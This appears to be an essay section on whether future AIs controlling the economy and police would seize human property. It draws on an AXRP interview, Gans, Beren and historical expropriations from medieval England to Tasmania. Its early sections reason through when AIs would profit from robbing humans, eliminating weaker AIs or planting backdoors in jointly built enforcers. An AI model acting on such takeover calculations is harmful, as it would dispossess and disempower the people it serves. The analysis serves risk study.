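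Even if the strongest AIs felt safe from everyone, they would have to consider how weaker AIs would respond to their taking human property. In the AXRP interview, Filan and Assadi discuss an economy in which the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. Suppose the best AIs pay the weaker ones 40 a year and could take another 5 a year from human property. If the seizure frightened the weaker AIs into demanding an eighth more pay, the extra 5 a year would cancel the best AIs' gain.

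Filan replies that the best AIs could also get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. A person who conquered Alaska couldn't make copies of himself there, so AIs have a stronger motive for conquest than people do. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own hardware, and that small, cheap models may always be best for simple, repetitive jobs. If they are, killing them would achieve little, because the best AIs would have to build more. If either of Assadi's points is right, human owners would benefit without having to do anything, but only if the weaker AIs saw an attack on humans as a warning that they could be next.

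### Would robbing humans make an AI look like a thief?

*Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs would not take the robbing of humans as a warning that they could be robbed too. People who see a farmer collecting eggs from his hen don't conclude that he would steal from his neighbours. AIs could likewise, without inconsistency, have a strict rule against robbing one another and no rule against robbing humans.

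When an AI robs a human, other AIs have reason to trust it less only if some trustworthy AIs leave humans alone. Suppose one AI in ten would rob other AIs if it got the chance, and all of these would also rob humans. If all the trustworthy AIs rob humans too, the chance that an AI seen robbing a human is dangerous to other AIs remains 10 per cent. If half of the trustworthy AIs leave humans alone, the chance rises to about 18 per cent. If all of them do, only a dangerous AI would rob a human, so the other AIs can be certain that the robber is dangerous to them.

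So whether the egg-collecting analogy holds depends on whether respectable AIs already treat humans the way people treat hens. Either custom could sustain itself. If AIs expected others to shun them for robbing humans, they would avoid doing it, so robbing humans would be a reliable sign that an AI was dangerous. This is why Assadi cares so much about AIs joining the existing property system early, while they still have to work with people.

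He doesn't think AIs would relate to humans as humans relate to animals. People can't trade with ants, he argues, because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he takes from the AI researcher Katja Grace. He instead compares humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, and AIs to Amazon. Amazon doesn't take the man's stall, even though he might never understand its corporate structure or software.

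This comparison assumes what it needs to prove, because the ice-cream seller can call the police if Amazon takes his stall, whereas in the test case the AIs are the police. Perhaps a better comparison is a small child who has inherited a fortune. The child can neither manage nor defend the money, but the law protects it anyway. Adults may support this partly because they were all children once and many have children of their own. No AI has been a human, so AIs would instead have to believe that they could one day be in a position like that of the human owners.

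Filan applies this idea to humans. Someone who expects much more capable AIs has a reason to set them a good example by not killing pigs. Yet he has the impression that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, although more of them are vegetarian than in the general population. Assadi replies that few humans have thought about the matter, while every AI will know that stronger AIs are coming. He also says that animals don't observe any rule against killing, so humans who kill them aren't breaking a shared rule. But the people Filan describes have thought about it, and most of them still seem unpersuaded by the argument for setting a precedent.

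### Inspection, enforcers and mergers

AIs may have better ways of judging one another than watching how they treat humans. The supplement suggests that they could inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could easily see they were trustworthy. Two AIs could jointly build a third to represent them both, or might merge into one. Humans couldn't take part in these arrangements, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one built to cheat them.

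Good inspection would make a reputation for robbing humans nearly irrelevant. In the example where half of the trustworthy AIs leave humans alone, an AI that robs humans has an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous to other AIs. If it then passes an inspection that catches 99 per cent of dangerous AIs and never fails a trustworthy one, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent, so other AIs can safely do business with it.

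Assadi doubts that inspection will become this good. He points out that even fully rational parties can fail to agree, because they have secrets they can't safely reveal or can't bind their future selves. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI that handed over its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, might not prove much. He finds jointly built enforcers, which he calls "treaty bots", more intriguing. But one party could hide a backdoor in the treaty bot that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find.

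This last problem could give humans some allies. If only the strongest AIs can check a treaty bot's design, weaker AIs are as helpless as humans and would have reason to prefer cruder rules that anyone can check, such as a ban on taking registered property. A technology that let all AIs trust one another would remove this reason.

Experiments on today's language models can't settle how far AIs would trust one another. Researchers can have models play games in which each may share, cheat or punish, but the experimenter enforces the rules and the models can't change them. Models that lose these games also don't lose anything they own. Even if models cooperated in every round, that would be little evidence of how they would behave if they ran the courts and the police.

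### An AI that fears its own agents

AIs might also hesitate to seize property because they couldn't control the agent that seized it for them. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models an economy as a jungle in which the strong can take everything from the weak. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power. Seizing more resources would help it make paperclips, but Gans assumes that it can gain power only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power.

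The specialist would be stronger than its maker and would want resources for itself, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources too. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it doesn't switch the specialist on. It has the same problem with the specialist that humans have with the paperclip AI. It can still build research AIs that have no power to take anything, but it has to get its resources by trade. Gans concludes that humans are therefore no worse off for its existence.

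The conclusion depends heavily on the specialist always rebelling. Suppose the paperclip AI can get 10 by trading, or 100 if an obedient specialist seizes everything. If the chance of obedience is above one in ten, the paperclip AI does better on average by switching the specialist on. Gans also acknowledges that his argument fails for an AI that can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals, and he leaves open whether such an AI is possible.

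In the test case, AIs already run the police, so they could seize human property without building anything new. They would still need to trust whoever carried out the seizure. An agency that collected 5 per cent of the world's wealth might keep it and use it against the AIs that sent the agency.

Gans and the supplement can't both be right about how well AIs control what they build. If AIs can build an enforcer they all trust, they can also build a thief that is just as trustworthy to them. Humans would therefore lose two protections if AIs got better at controlling what they build, because AIs would have less to fear from their own agents and less need to judge one another by how they treated humans.

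### One AI, several AIs and successive generations

Assadi concedes that his argument doesn't apply if a single AI holds all the power, but he thinks this outcome is unlikely. It would probably require a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether this happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if that number is above one. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that the number for AI has recently been above one. But during an explosion AIs would have a fixed supply of chips and would have to generate their own data, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

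This is a personal guess, based on estimates he calls extremely noisy. Several AIs could also end up acting as one. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* counts copies as a single AI if they work towards the same goal, however many there are, and suggests that rivals might agree to build one successor. Assadi accepts that a well-coordinated society of AIs that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy would be about as dangerous to owners as a single AI.

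If several AIs with different goals share power, robbing humans may not upset the balance between them. Suppose three equally strong AIs each own 30% of all wealth and humans own the other 10%. Any two AIs could overpower the third. If the three split the humans' wealth equally, each would own about 33%. Any two could still overpower the third, but whatever kept them from doing so before would still be in place.

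Assadi invokes Martin Niemöller, the German pastor whose poem regrets his silence when the Nazis came for other people. Niemöller supported Hitler at first but became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. His story is a good warning that persecutors may not stop where one expects. But the people in the poem could have spoken up for him later if he had helped them in time, which humans couldn't do for an AI.

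Human owners would therefore depend on AIs finding it hard to agree on a line between human and AI property. Assadi points out that most natural divisions don't lead to war, and he thinks the division between humans and AIs will seem less natural if many kinds of AI work in organisations alongside people. Ownership could also be mixed. A law against human property would have to deal with a trust that an AI manages for a human family, a company that humans and AIs own together, and perhaps a digital copy of a human brain. Each would give some AI a reason to object. Assadi also warns that denying AIs rights would unite them. He cites slave revolts that ended in the indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

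His argument is most likely to hold for successive generations of AI. Suppose the A systems think there is a 90 per cent chance that a later generation will be able to rob them. They also think the probability that such a generation would do so is 10 per cent if AIs have always respected human property, and 50 per cent if they haven't. Robbing humans then raises the A systems' risk of losing everything by 36 percentage points, far more than they would accept for a gain of 5 per cent. They would still refrain if they put the chance of later AIs being strong enough at only about 12 per cent. But if that chance were 90 per cent and the precedent raised the probability of robbery only from 10 to 14 per cent, the added risk would be 3.6 points, and they would rob humans.

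The A systems would also have to believe that the AIs after them had something to fear. A generation that knew it was the last could rob its predecessors without worrying that a successor would rob it. Each earlier generation would then expect to be robbed anyway and lose this reason for restraint, including the AIs that had to decide whether to rob humans. Peace breaks down the same way in Salib and Goldstein's trading game when both sides know which round is the last. Filan suggests that AI design might eventually reach a physical limit. Assadi thinks this is far off, and that changing fashions could make even a perfectly efficient AI obsolete.

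AIs might also avoid obsolescence by being upgraded. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan expects upgrading AIs to be easier, since engineers can design them with upgrades in mind. An A system confident of becoming a C system would have no more sympathy with retired humans than C did.

A systems that can't count on upgrades have to defend human owners before becoming rentiers themselves, because they can threaten to stop working only while someone still needs their work. Once they retire, both they and the humans depend on the B systems having the same worry about C.

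## What happened to owners who were no longer powerful or useful

Many owners in history were in a position like that of the humans and the retired A systems, because rulers no longer needed their soldiers, skills or money. Some lost everything within months, while others stayed rich for generations.

### Lenders a king could replace

Jews settled in England after the Norman Conquest of 1066. The Church forbade Christians to charge one another interest, and the Crown kept Jews out of almost every occupation except lending. The king could have seized the lenders' property at any time, but for more than a century the Crown mostly taxed them instead. Barzel (1992) argues in *Confiscation by the Ruler* that taxing them brought in more money.

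Suppose the lenders have £100 out on loan at 43 per cent a year, about the usual rate. A king who seized their bonds would get the £100, but as a Christian he couldn't charge interest on it or renew the loans. If he could earn 10 per cent by using the money elsewhere, he would make £10 a year. By taxing away half of the lenders' interest, he would make nearly £22 a year. If untaxed competitors offer his subjects cheaper loans, the lenders earn less interest and he can collect less tax. Once he can collect less than £10 a year, he gains by seizing the bonds.

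Barzel finds that the timing fits. Italian bankers began lending in England in 1223 and were prominent by mid-century. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' movable property, and in 1290 Edward I expelled them all. Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, had already explained the seizures in a similar way, and North and Weingast followed him. Veitch cites a rough estimate by E. A. Bond, based on a tax of 1274, that the Jews in England owned no more than about £6,000 in total. Italian merchants spent over £23,000 on English wool in a typical year.

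In *The political economy of expulsion*, Koyama (2010) rejects this explanation. The Italians lent only to a small elite, so they didn't directly replace the Jewish lenders. Edward didn't owe the Jews money, and he gained little from what he took, because he gave their best houses to his supporters and never collected most of the £20,000 in debts he seized. He gained much more from Parliament, which voted him a tax of £116,346.

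Landowners in Parliament had come to hate Jewish lending because of how the Crown exploited it. Henry III had demanded £13,333 from the Jews in 1241 and £40,000 in 1244. To pay such sums, lenders had to sell their bonds cheaply, often to courtiers who then took the borrowers' land. In 1275 Edward I agreed to end the lending in return for a tax on wool, but he enforced the ban loosely and later considered lifting it. By 1290 Parliament no longer trusted him. Expelling the Jews made his promise to end the lending credible, because he could not go back to taxing their loans.

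On this account, Edward made a credible commitment to one group of owners by ruining another. Koyama concludes that the rise of Parliament made England's Jews less safe, even though it gave landowners more control over the king. Barzel and Koyama disagree about what replaced the lenders, but both say the king had found a better source of money, so the replacement condition no longer protected the lenders.

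Philip IV of France attacked two groups of lenders. *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) describes how soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the morning of 22 July 1306. On 13 October 1307, Philip's agents arrested the Knights Templar, a Christian military order that had become a major lender. The Templars had weapons, estates across Europe and the pope's protection, but in 1312 the pope dissolved the order and gave most of its land to a rival order, the Hospitallers.

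Barzel points out that Italians already had a major role in French finance by then, but he has too little evidence to test his theory on France. *Philip IV the Fair and the Templar properties* describes the king's motives as unresolved. The Templars are therefore a much weaker example of replacement than theorists sometimes suggest.

### Samurai, lords and moneylenders

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors and made up 5 or 6 per cent of its roughly 30 million people. Most lived on hereditary stipends from a regional lord or from the shogun, the country's military ruler. After the shogun fell in 1868, a new central government abolished the lords' domains and took over paying the stipends. In 1873 it created a conscript army, so it no longer needed a warrior class. Around that time, the stipends used up to half of state revenue, according to SamuraiWiki.

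Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, reports that the stipends of the domains' samurai retainers had already fallen by 44 per cent when the central government took over paying them in 1871. The shogun's retainers, who had been on the losing side, lost about 82 per cent.

At the end of 1873 the government offered samurai with small stipends a buyout worth six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. In 1876 it forced the rest to exchange their stipends for bonds. According to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*, people with stipends of ¥1,000 a year or more received bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' income at 5 per cent interest, so the interest replaced 25 to 37.5 per cent of their old income. People with smaller stipends received bonds worth up to 14 years' income at up to 7 per cent interest, which could replace as much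 as 98 per cent. But many domains had already cut the stipends of high-ranking samurai by 90 per cent.

The lords did much better than their samurai retainers. In 1869 the government let each lord keep a tenth of his domain's revenue, which was often more than he had lived on before. According to Nakamura, the lords generally became rentiers or capitalists, while many of their retainers became wage earners or fell into the lower classes. The theory of limited-access orders predicts this difference. The lords had territories and soldiers to hand over, so the government had reason to buy their consent. By 1876 the retainers had much less to bargain with. When samurai from Satsuma rebelled the next year, the conscript army defeated them within eight months.

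Some samurai agreed that they should not be paid for doing nothing. In 1874 Abei Iwane wrote an angry letter to his governor because local officials would not let him give up his stipend. He argued that a person who takes an unearned income for even a day deprives someone else of a day's labour.

How the government treated the domains' creditors is even more informative, because it dealt with several kinds at about the same time. It cancelled ¥39 million of the domains' ¥74 million domestic debt and replaced another ¥24 million with bonds worth only about ¥9 million at January 1875 market prices. Big moneylenders in Osaka went bankrupt one after another. The domains had come to rely less on these lenders because they had learned to cover their spending by issuing paper money.

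Yet the government paid foreign creditors ¥3.45 million in cash on debts of ¥4 million. It also quietly let domains repay more than ¥3.6 million borrowed from farmers, because it feared armed revolts. The foreign creditors had governments with warships behind them, but the moneylenders could make no threat comparable to theirs or the farmers'.

### The princes' pensions

When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 Indian princes ruled their own states. Most joined their states to India and gave up their power, and in return the new government promised many of them a yearly tax-free payment called a privy purse. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed these payments. Acemoglu thinks this kind of bargain is hard to make credible.

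By 1970 the purses cost about 48 million rupees a year, less than a tenth of a rupee for each Indian. That year Indira Gandhi's government proposed a constitutional amendment to abolish them, but it narrowly failed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from the princes, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Gandhi won a large majority in the March 1971 election, and in December parliament passed an amendment abolishing the purses. The constitution had delayed their abolition by little more than a year.

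India abolished the princes' purses even though they cost little, because abolition was popular and hardly anyone else had a similar payment to lose. But the princes kept their palaces and much of their other private wealth, which they owned under the same law as other rich Indians. Several turned palaces into hotels. Land reform reduced their estates, but it applied to other large landowners too.

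Assadi cites Indian royal houses that kept their lands until 1948 as evidence that conquerors often leave property alone. The British left many princes in place, but they also relied on them as allies. After 1948 the princes were no longer useful to the government, so their treatment from then on is a closer test of whether rulers respect the property of owners they don't need.

### How an aristocracy can lose without being robbed

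Owners can also lose their position while everyone respects their property. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren argues that this happened to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best, even though the new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, which their capital could have funded.

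Beren's main explanation is that the new wealth took new forms. Factories were riskier than land but could earn far more, and many industrialists started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so they didn't need an aristocrat's money. Even an aristocrat who tried to invest in everything would have missed some of the new wealth, because an investor can't buy a share in a company that doesn't exist yet or whose founder doesn't want to sell.

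Landowners also didn't know what the new businesses were worth. A landlord who knew that a field would earn a farmer 10 a year above his living costs could charge nearly 10 in rent. If a factory on the same field would earn 100, but the landlord guessed 20 and charged that, the industrialist could keep 80 and build another factory. Beren expects AIs to build up their own wealth in the same way, even if humans own all the capital at first.

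Beren adds that shareholders often have little control over their companies' managers, and would have even less if the managers were AIs that thought faster and knew more. Humans could therefore lose control of companies long before they lost their shares.

The original owners' share of the economy can fall quickly even as they grow richer. Suppose humans own everything at first, and their holdings grow by 50 per cent each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, the economy is 1,024 times as large and human holdings are about 58 times as large, so humans are much richer but own less than 6 per cent of the total. Beren likewise expects living standards to rise while human control declines. This calculation assumes that humans reinvest income from their property. If they spent it all, their holdings would not grow, and they would end up with about 0.1 per cent.

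Britain is a good place to test the argument because no revolution dispossessed its landowners. In the 1870s about 7,000 families owned some four-fifths of the land. Cheap imported grain cut the price of wheat by about 60 per cent between 1877 and 1894, which brought down farm rents. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws. Parliament raised the top rate of tax on estates at death from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949.

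A family that paid the 80 per cent rate in full would keep 20 per cent of its wealth after one death and 4 per cent after two. This comes close to expropriation, and Beren's argument about markets doesn't explain it. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory explains it better, because the tax rose after workers got the vote. But families could avoid much of the tax by giving property to their heirs early. Those who owned land under growing cities, such as the Grosvenors in London, became richer than ever.

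The British case therefore supports Beren's claim that owners can lose their dominance without a general seizure. It is weaker evidence on whether owners with no power at all would keep their property, because landowners still made the laws during most of the Industrial Revolution. Rich manufacturers were also their allies, because they held property under the same law, paid the same death duties and often bought country estates themselves.

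### Buying and taking Native American land

In North America, European settlers bought some land from Native Americans and took other land by force. In "Raid or Trade?" (1994), the economist Terry Anderson and the law professor Fred McChesney argue that the choice depended on how much the settlers stood to lose by fighting.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers, who have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war for it. If the war would cost them 30, they expect to gain 50 by fighting, so they would rather buy the land at any price below 50. If the tribe that owns it will accept no less than 40, the two sides can make a deal. Now suppose the national army does the fighting and taxpayers bear 25 of the cost. The settlers then expect to gain 75 from war, so they will pay no more than 25, and the tribe won't sell.

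Anderson and McChesney argue that something like this happened as the United States built up a standing army in the mid-nineteenth century. Settlers no longer had to do so much of the fighting themselves, and battles became more common. In the example, the settlers' chance of winning a war limits what they will pay, so a signed treaty from one of the earlier purchases doesn't prove that the tribe got a fair price or could safely have refused to sell.

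The Cherokees tried hard to protect themselves by lawful means. They had treaties with the federal government, many of them farmed as their white neighbours did, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution. But Georgia wanted their land, and Congress passed a law in 1830 to promote moving tribes west. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Andrew Jackson's government did not protect the Cherokees. In 1835 a small group without authority from the Cherokee government signed away the tribe's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. In 1838 soldiers began forcing out those who remained, and thousands died.

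Cherokee farms were productive, but settlers could farm the same land, so the Cherokees' work gave them little protection. Thomas Jefferson had wanted the tribes to farm more intensively so that they would need less land and could part with the rest. Assadi blames Jackson's switch to removal on racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep settlers out. He thinks removal was a mistake even from the point of view of white Americans, because it made other tribes distrust American offers and made later wars worse.

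If this is right, breaking the treaties set a harmful precedent, as Assadi's focal-point argument predicts, but this did not prevent the removal. Georgians got the land, while soldiers, taxpayers and settlers elsewhere suffered much of the harm from the later wars.

### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything from a weaker group was in the stronger group's interest. Several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived there when British colonists arrived in 1803. The colonists later wanted the island's grasslands for sheep. Aboriginal people fought back and killed more than 200 colonists, but most of the Aboriginal population died from violence or disease. In the 1830s the colonial government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died too. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today are descended from women who lived with seal hunters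 on nearby islands.

The government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with Tasmanian groups that were still fighting, although Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In 1846 Aboriginal people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country by agreement and were not prisoners. They couldn't make the colony keep the bargain they had made.

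Assadi concludes from these cases that AIs are more likely to seize human property if a separate and very powerful AI society meets humans suddenly than if the two mix gradually. The Cherokees are a difficult case for this view, because they had traded with settlers, signed treaties with them and married into their families for generations.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives a rough judgement of each group's position when those in power decided what to do with it.

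| Owners | Still useful? | Able to inflict costs? | Same law as powerful owners? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish lenders in England | Much less than before | No | No | Lost houses and loans; left with what they could carry |
| Templars in France | Unclear | Somewhat | No | Lost everything |
| Japanese lords | Not for long | Yes | No | Lost their domains; stayed rich |
| Samurai retainers | Much less than before | Somewhat | No | Received bonds, many of them small |
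| Osaka moneylenders | Less than before | No | Partly | Lost most of what domains owed them |
| Indian princes | No | Hardly | For private wealth, not for purses | Lost purses; kept much private wealth |
| British landed families | Somewhat | Yes, through Parliament | Yes | Declined over generations; some still very rich |
| Cherokees | Little | Somewhat | No | Lost their eastern land |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | No | Yes | No | Lost the whole island |

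Owners tended to fare better when they shared a law with powerful owners. This helps explain what happened to British estates, and why the princes lost their purses but kept their palaces. The ability to do harm was a less reliable protection. Assadi told AXRP that insurgents can often do serious damage to much stronger opponents, and the Aboriginal Tasmanians did. But a threat protects property only if the stronger side would rather make concessions than fight. Japan's government chose to pay its foreign creditors, while Tasmania's colonists chose to fight.

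These comparisons are only suggestive. Nine cases can't separate three possible causes, and someone else might fill in the table differently. Theorists also tend to choose cases that suit their theories, and a confiscation leaves a more dramatic record than a century in which nobody touches an estate. Today many millions of retired people live on pensions, shares and bonds without producing anything, and most governments leave their property alone. A fair sample would include them, although they can vote and have children who work.

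In all of these cases, both sides were human. This sometimes made things worse, since religious hatred contributed to the expulsion of England's Jews and racism to the removal of the Cherokees. An AI that didn't care about humans might have no such hatred. But being human also helped many owners find a new place in society when they lost their old one. A samurai could become a teacher or a policeman, and an indebted duke could marry an heiress. The humans in the test case could not find work so easily, and they could not marry into the new ruling class.
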